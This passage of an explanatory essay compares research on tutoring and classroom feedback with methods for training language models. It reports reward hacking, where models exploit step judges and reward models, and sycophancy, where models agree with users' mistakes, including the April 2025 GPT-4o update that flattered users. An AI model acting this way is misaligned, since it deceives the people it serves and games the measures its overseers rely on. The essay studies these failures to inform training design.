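In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom wrote that one-to-one tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above 98% of an ordinary class. According to Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, the figure came from two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth-, fifth- and eighth-graders to whole-class teaching, tutoring or "mastery learning" for three weeks. The pupils studied probability or map-making, which the researchers chose because the pupils hadn't studied them before. On the final test, the tutored pupils scored about two standard deviations higher than those taught as a class.

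But the tutored pupils also took a quiz after each unit, and those who fell short of a set score got corrections and then a second quiz. In the third week of Anania's experiment, those pupils scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. In Burke's experiment, the extra work took about an hour a week.

The mastery group had whole-class lessons with the same sort of quizzes and corrections, so it gives a rough way to split the effect. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, use the averages from the two dissertations:

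tutoring alone = 1.91 − 1.06 = 0.85

The subtraction is valid only if the two effects are additive. If they are, more than half of Bloom's effect came from testing pupils and correcting their mistakes, which a teacher can do without tutoring.

The remaining 0.85 is normal for the kind of test Anania and Burke used. A 1982 meta-analysis of 65 tutoring studies, by Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, found an average of 0.84 on tests that researchers wrote to match the lessons, 0.27 on standardised tests, and 0.33 overall.

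Later reviews of randomised trials found effects near that average. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020), in *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning*, found an effect of 0.37 across 96 studies. The published version, *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (2024), reports 0.288 across 89 trials.

The effect also shrinks as programmes grow. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, combined 265 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.42. It was 0.55 for programmes with fewer than 100 pupils, 0.32 for those with 100 to 399, 0.25 for those with 400 to 999 and 0.14 for larger ones. Among American programmes that used standardised tests, the effects for the two largest size groups were 0.21 and 0.16. Only nine of the 265 trials had 1,000 pupils or more, but studies without random assignment also found small effects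 in large programmes. Nashville's public schools, for example, tutored over 4,000 pupils and saw a gain of 0.09 in reading and none in maths.

Kraft and colleagues can't fully explain the decline. Larger programmes tend to give each tutor more pupils and hold fewer sessions, and they are harder to run well. Small studies also often pick pupils of similar ability, whose scores vary less, which inflates the effect size.

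### From the final answer to each step

None of these averages shows why tutoring works. The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn examined one possible reason, the amount of reasoning a learner does between the tutor's responses. In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012), he distinguishes three kinds of software. Answer-based software responds to the pupil's final answer. Step-based software responds to each step the pupil enters, and substep-based software also discusses the reasoning behind a step.

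In the ticket problem, answer-based software marks £34 wrong, and the pupil has to search the whole solution for the mistake. Step-based software marks "25% of 40" wrong as soon as the pupil enters it. Substep-based software might then prompt the pupil with "What is the 25% a percentage of?" A human tutor can go into as much detail as seems useful.

It seems natural that finer feedback should teach more, since a short chain of reasoning is easier to debug than a long one. VanLehn tested this in a 2011 meta-analysis, and VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, gives the averages:

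| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software against no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based software against no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 |
| Substep-based software against no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutors against no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 |
| Step-based against answer-based software | 2 | 0.40 |
| Substep-based against step-based software | 11 | 0.16 |
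| Human tutors against step-based software | 10 | 0.21 |
| Human tutors against substep-based software | 5 | −0.12 |

VanLehn concluded that the benefit rises from answers to steps and then levels off, a pattern he calls the interaction plateau.

The evidence for the rise is weak, because only two effects compare step-based with answer-based tutoring directly. Subtracting their average effects against no tutoring gives 0.76 − 0.31 = 0.45, close to the 0.40 found in direct comparisons. But the same subtraction puts substep-based software 0.36 below step-based software, while direct comparisons put it 0.16 above. The groups of studies evidently differed in other ways, so the agreement on steps could be a coincidence.

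The plateau has better support, because some of the experiments gave every group the same content. In three of them, with 26, 21 and 12 students, a physics program either explained a concept in a paragraph or drew the same points out of the student in a dialogue. The dialogue never did better, although studies this small could easily miss a modest advantage. In a series of seven experiments, human tutors, two dialogue programs and a program that showed written explanations all taught physics about equally well. The one exception was that human tutors did better than the written explanations when students who had never taken physics worked with material written for those who had.

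Two other studies find little difference between people and programs. Ma, Adesope and colleagues (2014), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, combined 107 effects from 14,321 learners. Software that builds a model of what each pupil knows beat other teaching software by an effect size of 0.57 and did not differ significantly from human tutors (−0.11). Some of these programs respond only to final answers, though, so the 0.57 doesn't isolate the effect of feedback on steps. Olney and colleagues gave 34 tenth-graders weekly biology sessions, with a program one week and a human tutor the next. Compared with topics taught only in class, the program had an effect size of 0.71 and the human tutors 0.66. One to two weeks after tutoring, the effects were 0.36 and 0.39.

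### What makes tutoring work?

Nickow and colleagues say tutoring might help by giving pupils more teaching time, fitting the lesson to the pupil, allowing rapid feedback and creating a personal relationship. Most trials compare tutoring with ordinary lessons, so they measure the combined effect of all of these. Olney's tutored topics, for example, got about 35 extra minutes each.

Extra teaching time can't be the whole explanation for tutoring's effect. According to Education Next, the 1982 meta-analysis found tutoring about 50% more effective when it replaced lessons than when it was added to them.

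The relationship between tutor and pupil seems to add little to what pupils learn, judging by how well tutoring programs do compared with human tutors. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* also describes an experiment in which tutors who stayed with the same student were no more effective than tutors who rotated. But volunteers in an experiment nearly always do the work. Pupils in ordinary classrooms often lose focus, and a person they like may keep them working.

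Tutors reliably notice pupils' mistakes but rarely work out the misconceptions behind them. In one study, 95% of the errors that students didn't catch themselves led to some corrective discussion. Tutors became more effective when they were told which correct ideas a pupil lacked, but not when they were told about the pupil's misconceptions. Mostly they teach the right step again at the point where the pupil went wrong, and that seems to be enough for most pupils.

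Research on tutoring predicts that judging each step should teach a model more than judging the final answer, and that judging anything smaller than a step should add little. It also predicts that correcting a model's own attempts should teach it more than showing it a teacher's solutions. This second prediction is less certain, because tutors both correct attempts and show solutions, and beginners often learn well from worked examples. It also suggests that a correction should come at the model's mistake but needn't explain why the model made it.

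### Judging steps in a model's work

Machine-learning researchers call the two options outcome supervision, which judges the final answer, and process supervision, which judges each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared them on school maths in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Both led to about the same share of correct final answers, and outcome supervision needed fewer labels. But some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and reducing their number required either process supervision or a reward model that imitated it. With the best methods, 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers contained faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the previous best system.

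*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step-by-step feedback, using harder problems. OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions, and for most solutions they stopped at the first mistake. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The step-trained model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time and the answer-trained model 72.4%. The most common answer was correct 69.6% of the time.

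The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so part of the six-point gap might come from the data. A smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels. But Lightman and colleagues used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions, and the model that wrote those solutions did not learn from the step labels. The experiments therefore tested how well a reward model learns to judge solutions, whereas the tutoring studies tested pupils who solved problems themselves.

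Later experiments did use step scores to train the model that writes the answers. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), Shao, Wang and colleagues found that step scores worked somewhat better than answer scores in RL. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that it matters what the step score measures. They score a step by how much it changes the chance of success:

progress = P(correct answer after the step) − P(correct answer before it)

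Setlur and colleagues score each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer, which they estimate by having a second model try to finish the solution. Suppose a model that has reached "the new price is £44" has a 25% chance of getting the right answer. If "a quarter of 44 is 11" raises that chance to 95%, the step scores +0.70. If "25% of 40 is 10" lowers it to 0, the step scores −0.25. A true but useless remark, such as "£44 is more than £40", scores about zero, although a judge who checked only whether each step was correct would approve of it. In RL, adding these progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards, and the model needed a fifth to a sixth as many attempts to reach the same accuracy.

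So the first half of the prediction mostly holds in direct comparisons, which makes it more surprising that some of the best-known reasoning models learned without step scores.

### Why reasoning models learned from final answers

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a program that checked the result and the format. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report from the Chinese lab Moonshot, describes another strong reasoning model trained without a process reward model.

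DeepSeek tried using a learned judge to reward each step, and the R1 paper gives three reasons for dropping it. Steps in general reasoning are hard to separate. Checking whether each step is right is also difficult, because automatic labels were poor and people can't label enough steps. Finally, the model being trained learns to get higher scores from the judge without reasoning better. A program that compares the final answer with £33 is much harder to exploit in this way.

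A common way to label steps automatically is to have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count how often it gets the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that reward models trained on such labels were worse at locating mistakes than those trained on labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. These labels can be wrong because a model may recover from a wrong step and still get the right answer, or make a mistake after a correct step. The large tutoring programmes that Kraft and colleagues studied had a similar problem, since the version people could afford to expand was weaker than the one that had worked in small studies.

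A model tries the same problem many times, and comparing the attempts can also locate a mistake without step labels. This has no real counterpart in the classroom, where a pupil usually tries a homework problem once, so marking the final answer wrong doesn't show where the mistake is.

Recall the four attempts at the ticket problem, one right and three wrong. The right one counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Suppose all four begin with the same words, up to "the new price is £44". The total push on those words is

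0.75 − (3 × 0.25) = 0

The penalties for the correct first step cancel out exactly. The attempts differ only in what follows, where "a quarter of 44" gets +0.75 and each "25% of 40" gets −0.25, so the final scores in effect serve as feedback on the second step. Real attempts rarely share their exact wording, so the cancellation is less exact and requires more attempts.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) give a general version of this argument in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They prove that, if a model's data cover enough of the possible behaviour, learning from outcomes isn't fundamentally harder than learning from steps. The extra data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps, though that can still be a lot. Step scores should be much more useful for a task with hundreds of steps and few successes than they were in school maths.

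The other half of the prediction, that detail finer than a step adds little, has no clean test. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) scored every token. Their model needed only 40% as many training steps to reach the same training reward as a model trained with outcome scores, and its final reward was 6.9% higher. But they compared scoring tokens with scoring whole answers, and didn't test scoring each step of a solution. SDPO's word-by-word credit doesn't answer the question either, because its failure on new problems had more to do with what the teacher copy had seen than with the size of the unit.

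There is also reason to doubt that the plateau carries over to models. Pupils told that a step is wrong can usually work out the rest, so discussing the reasoning inside the step adds little. A model in basic RL doesn't work out what went wrong from a low score, so feedback on the reasoning inside a step may help it more.

### Why perfect solutions don't teach recovery

The second prediction concerns whose work the feedback is about. Suppose a model has learned the ticket problem only from perfect solutions, which all take a quarter of 44 after the line "the new price is £44". Then the model slips and writes "25% of 40 is 10". No demonstration contains that line, so none shows what to do next. The demonstrations do show that the next line subtracts the amount just found, so the model writes "44 − 10 = 34" and confidently gives that as its answer. More perfect solutions would make the slip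 rarer, but they would still contain no example of anyone noticing it.

Small slips add up over a long task. Suppose a learner goes wrong on 1% of steps and never recovers. Its chance of getting through 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the model instead has a 50% chance of correcting a mistake at each later step, it is on course at the end about 98% of the time, even though it makes mistakes at the same rate.

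Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) analysed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A slip can spoil every step that remains, which is half the task on average. With an error rate of ε and T steps, the expected number of bad steps can therefore grow like ε × T², so a task twice as long can go four times as wrong. Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), has four steps:

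1. Train a learner on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, mistakes included.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each situation the learner got into.
4. Add those answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

As long as the expert can recover from a mistake with a bounded loss, errors then grow roughly in proportion to T instead of T². Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game where a program had to steer from the screen image. With ordinary imitation, extra laps from the expert didn't help, since they all showed a kart in the middle of the track. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

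In step 3, the expert supplies the right next move from wherever the learner has ended up, without diagnosing why the learner got there. This is close to what VanLehn saw tutors do.

Language models have one advantage over the kart because their pre-training text includes examples of people catching their own mistakes. R1-Zero learned to check its work without demonstrations of checking. A model trained on flawless solutions may still be able to recover from mistakes but do so less often, as happened when self-distillation trained away words like "wait".

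### Correcting the model's own attempts

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The calculation resembles SDPO's, but the teacher is a separate, stronger model.

After the student writes "25% of", the teacher might give "44" a probability of 0.95. If the student has already written "25% of 40 is 10", the teacher might favour "Wait" as the next word. The student then learns how to recover from its own mistake.

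*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) compared distillation on a student model's own answers with distillation on fixed texts. Averaged over students of different sizes, using the student's own answers produced a gain over the untrained student that was 2.1 times as large for summarising, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. Students also generally did better when their own answers made up more of the training data. This comparison is the closest match to the classroom prediction, because the teacher stayed the same and the main change was whose text it commented on.

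The method then spread to reasoning models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes three versions of a model with 8 billion weights, all of which had first imitated solutions from larger models. Their scores are percentages on AIME 2024.

| Further training | Score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | None |
| RL | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

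Thinking Machines ran a similar test in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). A base model of the same size scored 60% after imitating solutions to 400,000 problems, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The lab estimated by extrapolation that imitation alone would have needed about 2 million problems to reach 70%. In December 2025 Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, which it had trained with on-policy distillation from several specialised teacher models at once.

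These results support the second prediction, within limits. The first limit is that working on one's own attempts isn't enough by itself. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights by RL on its own attempts, giving it only a score for each, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. When the same starting model was trained to imitate R1's solutions instead, it reached 72.6%. Similarly, in VanLehn's table, software that responded only to pupils' final answers had an effect size of just 0.31.

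The Qwen3 and Thinking Machines experiments also started with imitation. Correcting the next word does little good when the answer so far is hopeless, so a student needs to produce reasonable attempts before a teacher's corrections can help. VanLehn describes tutors who similarly work through the first problems themselves before they let the pupil take over.

The teacher must also judge the student's work using only the information the student has. Adhinarta and colleagues also trained models on the models' own attempts, but the teacher had seen a successful solution, and the models got no better or got worse on new coding problems. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher is a stronger model that sees only the question and the student's text, so a student without the solution could follow its advice.

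People can't supply a probability for every token, so human teachers would have to work more like DAgger's expert, finding the first wrong step and writing a better one. VanLehn wrote his chapter on human tutors partly for researchers who want people to teach robots and software agents, and he expects such teachers to be good at spotting errors and poor at explaining them. They may not say plainly that something is wrong. In one study, tutors directly acknowledged only 24% of students' errors and otherwise relied on hints, pauses and questions. A machine could easily miss the criticism that a pupil can read in these. VanLehn advises designers to let people point out the mistakes and have the machine invent its own test cases to work out how to fix them.

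## When does feedback make the learner worse?

The tutors VanLehn describes may have had good reason to soften their criticism. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) reviewed experiments going back to the early 1900s and found that more than a third of the feedback made people perform worse.

The two psychologists compared people who had received information about their performance with people who hadn't. Across 607 effect sizes, based on 23,663 observations, the average was 0.41 in favour of feedback, close to the averages in later reviews of classroom feedback. But a surprising number of the effects were below zero.

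Bad luck in small studies doesn't explain this many negative results. The collection has about 39 observations per effect. With 39 people in two equal groups, an effect size has a standard error of about 2/√39, or 0.32. If the true effect were 0.41 in every study, only about 10% of the results would be negative. This calculation is rough, because some studies were much smaller than others, but Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that chance couldn't explain the result. Whether the feedback was good or bad news doesn't explain it either, since news of failure and news of success had about the same average effect.

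Psychologists had overlooked the bad results for decades. In *Feedback Interventions* (1998), Kluger and DeNisi partly blamed an influential 1956 review in which Ammons wrote that feedback increases both learning and motivation. One of Ammons's examples was a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Its inventor had reported that it usually helped, but Ammons left out the inventor's finding that it reduced learning in some cases, such as Russian vocabulary.

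### Attention to the task, to effort or to oneself

Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is feedback intervention theory, which assumes that people compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap. Attention is limited, so people act only on the gaps they are thinking about. Feedback can direct their attention to the details of the task ("which price does the 25% come off?"), to effort ("I should try harder") or to the self ("am I stupid?"). The theory predicts that feedback helps less as attention moves from the task towards the self, because worrying about yourself uses up attention that the task needs and causes feelings that interfere with it.

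To test this, they sorted the effects by features of the feedback and the task. These are some of the averages, which Hattie and Timperley reprinted in their 2007 review:

| Feature | Average effect with it | Average effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback gives the correct solution | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Feedback shows change since earlier attempts | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Feedback includes praise | 0.09 | 0.34 |
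| Feedback is discouraging | −0.14 | 0.33 |
| Situation threatens self-esteem | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Task is complex | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| People also have a set goal | 0.51 | 0.30 |

Both praise and discouragement were associated with poor results, as would be expected if both make people think about themselves. Correct solutions were associated with better results, which agrees with the classroom research on correct-answer feedback. Feedback seemed to help least on complex tasks, where people need it most, which is a problem for teachers.

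Nobody assigned these features at random, so the rows overlap. For example, feedback that includes praise may also leave out the solution. The collection also covers much more than schools, and Kluger and DeNisi say their theory is mostly about motivation, not learning. The average effect of 0.41 therefore can't be used to predict how much a model would gain from feedback.

Threatened self-esteem is only part of the reason feedback can make a learner worse. Two of Kluger and DeNisi's arguments would apply even to a learner with no self-esteem, so developers have reason to consider them.

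### When "wrong" sets off the wrong change

People who hear that they have failed tend to try something different. If the feedback doesn't help them rule out wrong ideas, they may swap one wrong idea for another or give up a good one. A pupil who knows only that £34 is wrong might decide the mistake was in the first step and abandon the correct £44. Pupils who keep changing their method when told only that they are wrong can end up doing worse than pupils who keep the same method.

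Basic RL has no such step, because a low score doesn't send the model looking for a new theory.

A model in conversation offers a closer parallel. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a test in which the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This gives the model no reason to reject its answer, so a model that gives in makes the same mistake as the pupil who abandons the £44. For a substantial minority of questions, the study's reward models gave higher average scores to giving in than to standing firm. Training can therefore teach a model to make futile changes, even though training doesn't itself change the model in that way.

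### When the score becomes the goal

Kluger and DeNisi also argue that people may start to pursue good feedback instead of good performance. A pupil who wants a tick can copy a classmate's answer. Most pupils also have other reasons to learn, but RL changes a model only in the direction of higher scores. If a bad answer can score well, training will make it more likely, which researchers call reward hacking.

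Feedback from a reward model can make a language model worse, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this damage at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results using the large model's scores, which they called the "gold" scores.

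The small reward model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The simplest version of the experiment had no further training: the language model wrote n answers, and the small reward model picked its favourite. The gold score then followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and it grows slowly as n increases. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the formula gives:

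| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Picking the best of 22,000 answers is then no better than picking the best of 6, and picking the best of 24 million gives no gain at all. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. RL followed a similar curve with a slightly different formula.

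A likely cause of the fall in quality is that optimisation finds unusual answers, which the reward model scores wrongly because its training data contained nothing like them. Random error alone wouldn't cause the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is a real gain in quality and the other half is noise, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

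A standard precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from where it started, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. In these experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Larger reward models and more labels did help, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

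How far can developers safely push, then, with a given number of labels? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models, a judge with 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain is roughly

gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. The formula fits their results closely. It means that K should grow only as fast as log M. Beyond that, further optimisation adds little and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41%.

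### How agreement turns into a habit

People like being agreed with, so a model can win approval by agreeing when it shouldn't. This is called sycophancy, and it is probably the clearest case of a learner seeking good feedback at the expense of good work. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that answers matching a user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in comparisons, and that optimising against preference models sometimes made answers less truthful.

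Shapira and colleagues worked out how a slight bias in the labels grows. Suppose a user says the ticket costs £34, and the model agrees in a share p of its answers. The labels have led the reward model to score agreement g points higher than correction. If all agreeing answers score the same, and all correcting ones do too, the ideal model under RLHF will agree in a share

p × exp(g/β) / (p × exp(g/β) + 1 − p)

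where β is again the penalty for drifting, as in direct preference optimisation. With p at 30% and both g and β at 1, agreement rises to 54%. With β at 0.5, it rises to 76%. A model that knows the answer well enough to agree only 1% of the time goes to just 2.7% in the first case. Sycophancy should therefore grow most where the model was already wavering.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, where the reward models favoured the correction. So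 preference training doesn't always make models more sycophantic.

The bias toward agreeable answers in preference labels looks weaker than many researchers had assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public collections of human choices. In Anthropic's, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, and the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers from competing models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew annotators from five countries. The gap was often widest where the user was right and agreeing was therefore not a fault.

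There were exceptions. When a user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. The gap evidently depends a lot on who does the judging and what instructions they are given.

These findings can fit with the reward models' bias. If users in the data are usually right, answers that agree with them will usually deserve to be preferred. But a label doesn't include the reason for the preference, so a reward model can learn that agreement is good when the judges chose the answer only because it was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't train any models on the labels to test it.

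### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, millions of people saw feedback make a model worse. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

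OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The update also changed, among other things, how the model used fresh data and its memory of users, so we can't tell from the incident how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

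Before release, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But automatic evaluations looked good, although none of them measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released it. Its trials with users rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so a model that has learned to win approval will do well in them.

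Models vary widely in how sycophantic they are. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to almost 48%. Adding a short user profile before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 points on average. Adding the profile didn't change the models' weights, so training feedback can't be the only source of sycophancy.

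### Would critiques be safer?

Unlike a label, a critique can include the reason for a judgment. For example, "Good, because the fare really is £33" makes clear that the praise is for being right rather than for agreeing. Developers can also inspect the reason before training.

But much depends on what the critic values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this, although their AI judge gave scores but no critiques. They had Claude Opus write marking guides for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony told the judge to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a guide that promoted the value and another with a guide that promoted its opposite.

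After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is small, and the researchers had searched for values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went both ways. Still, a judge with written reasons can pass on a bias as readily as one without them if the reasons contain that bias.

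When developers turn critiques into revisions and weight those by a score, as Song and colleagues do, the model can still exploit flaws in the score. DeepSeek had that problem with a learned judge of reasoning steps. Imitating the revisions without any score removes the number to chase, but a model can still come to suit its critic. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 20 contain an obvious mistake and another 20 contain a subtle one. The critic catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, and the model learns to avoid whatever the critic catches:

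| Round of critiques | Obvious mistakes | Subtle mistakes | Subtle mistakes as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| After one | 2 | 16 | 89% |
| After two | 0.2 | 12.8 | 98% |

The model now makes 13 mistakes instead of 40. But the critic misses nearly all of the remaining kind, so it will overrate the model. Nothing rewards the model for hiding mistakes. If a score also rewarded it for satisfying the critic, subtle mistakes could become more common too.

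Yu and colleagues trained a critic model on a judge's opinion of its critiques, and the model learned to please the judge. People liked what it wrote, but its advice was less useful.

### Would demonstrations?

SFT trains a model to imitate demonstrations, not to maximize a score, so in the ideal case the model reproduces the demonstrators' habits as often as they occur. If demonstrators went along with a user's mistake about the ticket in 30% of the demonstrations, the model would go along with it about 30% of the time, and more training wouldn't raise that to 54% or 76%. This fits the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, in which a model that had gone through RL with human preferences was more sycophantic than a version with only supervised training.

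The model also copies whatever else is in the demonstrations, including mistakes, as with the unchecked web answers in *Critique Fine-Tuning*. However, the wrong solutions that Hou and colleagues added did help. Checking every final answer isn't enough, because a model can also pick up a harmful style, such as the overconfidence that Kim, Luo and colleagues found.

Demonstrations are therefore safer against the steady growth of a small bias, but they don't protect against a bad demonstrator. SFT on a person's answers would teach the model that person's mistakes, while the same person giving preference labels can reject a mistake they could have made themselves.

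### Which classroom harms reach models?

The harms in the upper levels of Kluger and DeNisi's theory have no counterpart in training. A gradient step doesn't embarrass a model, praise doesn't distract it from the ticket problem, and a run of failures can't make it give up. The poor average results for praise, discouragement and threats to self-esteem are therefore no reason to expect harsh critiques to harm a model, and neither is the drop in interest among Butler's graded pupils.

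Other harms also occur in models, but for different reasons. People benefit less from feedback on complex tasks partly because worry takes up attention they need, whereas a model struggles with hard tasks because its attempts rarely succeed or because it can't interpret the critique. The loss of transfer after heavy guidance has a parallel in self-distillation, where the cause is the information available to the teacher copy.

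The pursuit of good feedback carries over most directly to models, which have fewer defences against it than pupils do. In feedback intervention theory, people compare feedback with a goal, and Kluger and DeNisi advise managers to give feedback only alongside clear goals. A pupil who wants to understand percentages has some reason to distrust a tick for a lucky guess. In basic RL, the score is the only goal, so nothing counteracts a mistaken score unless developers add a safeguard, such as a penalty for drifting from the starting model or a second reward that measures something else. OpenAI had a reward of that kind before the GPT-4o update, and says the new signals weakened it.

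## Which kind of feedback gives most for the same human effort?

A user can give a thumbs-up in a moment, while an expert may need fifteen minutes to write a good answer. Feedback that improves a model less per example could therefore improve it more per hour of human work. Few experiments measure improvement per hour, and most of those that do compare only two kinds of feedback.

### Demonstrations or labels on a fixed budget

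Raghavendra and colleagues trained each model on between 100 and 20,000 examples. All, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of these were demonstrations, and the rest were preference labels. They trained the model on the demonstrations first, then on the labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO). They did this for summarising, general helpfulness, following instructions and school maths, in more than 1,000 training runs on models with up to 8 billion weights.

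Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone did best. With larger budgets, the best mix had more labels than demonstrations, often about three to one. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters, so a poor split wasted a lot of data.

Labels alone worked badly, especially in maths. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B often answered a maths problem with a single word or phrase, even when told to show step-by-step working. DPO penalises drifting from the starting model, which makes a completely new style of answering hard to learn. Weakening the penalty helped only slightly. The researchers read 50 of the model's answers after it had trained on 10,000 labels. The model now showed some working but still didn't follow the requested format, and its accuracy had barely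 improved.

Using 1,000 of those 10,000 examples as demonstrations solved the problem. Raghavendra and colleagues report that devoting even less than 10% of the budget to demonstrations improved results on analytical tests such as school maths by 15–20%. Expertise reversal also predicts that pupils do better with demonstrations first and practice later, but here the demonstrations mainly taught the model how to lay out an answer. In maths, even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

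These runs may undervalue labels, because each label compared two answers from a fixed collection instead of the model's own attempts.

The results so far assume that a demonstration and a label cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the maths data, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a label $0.0011. For human work, Raghavendra and colleagues took prices of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a label from other studies. They then tried price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial demonstrations, it was usually better to spend the money on labels. Spending a larger share on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or when demonstrations cost much less than labels.

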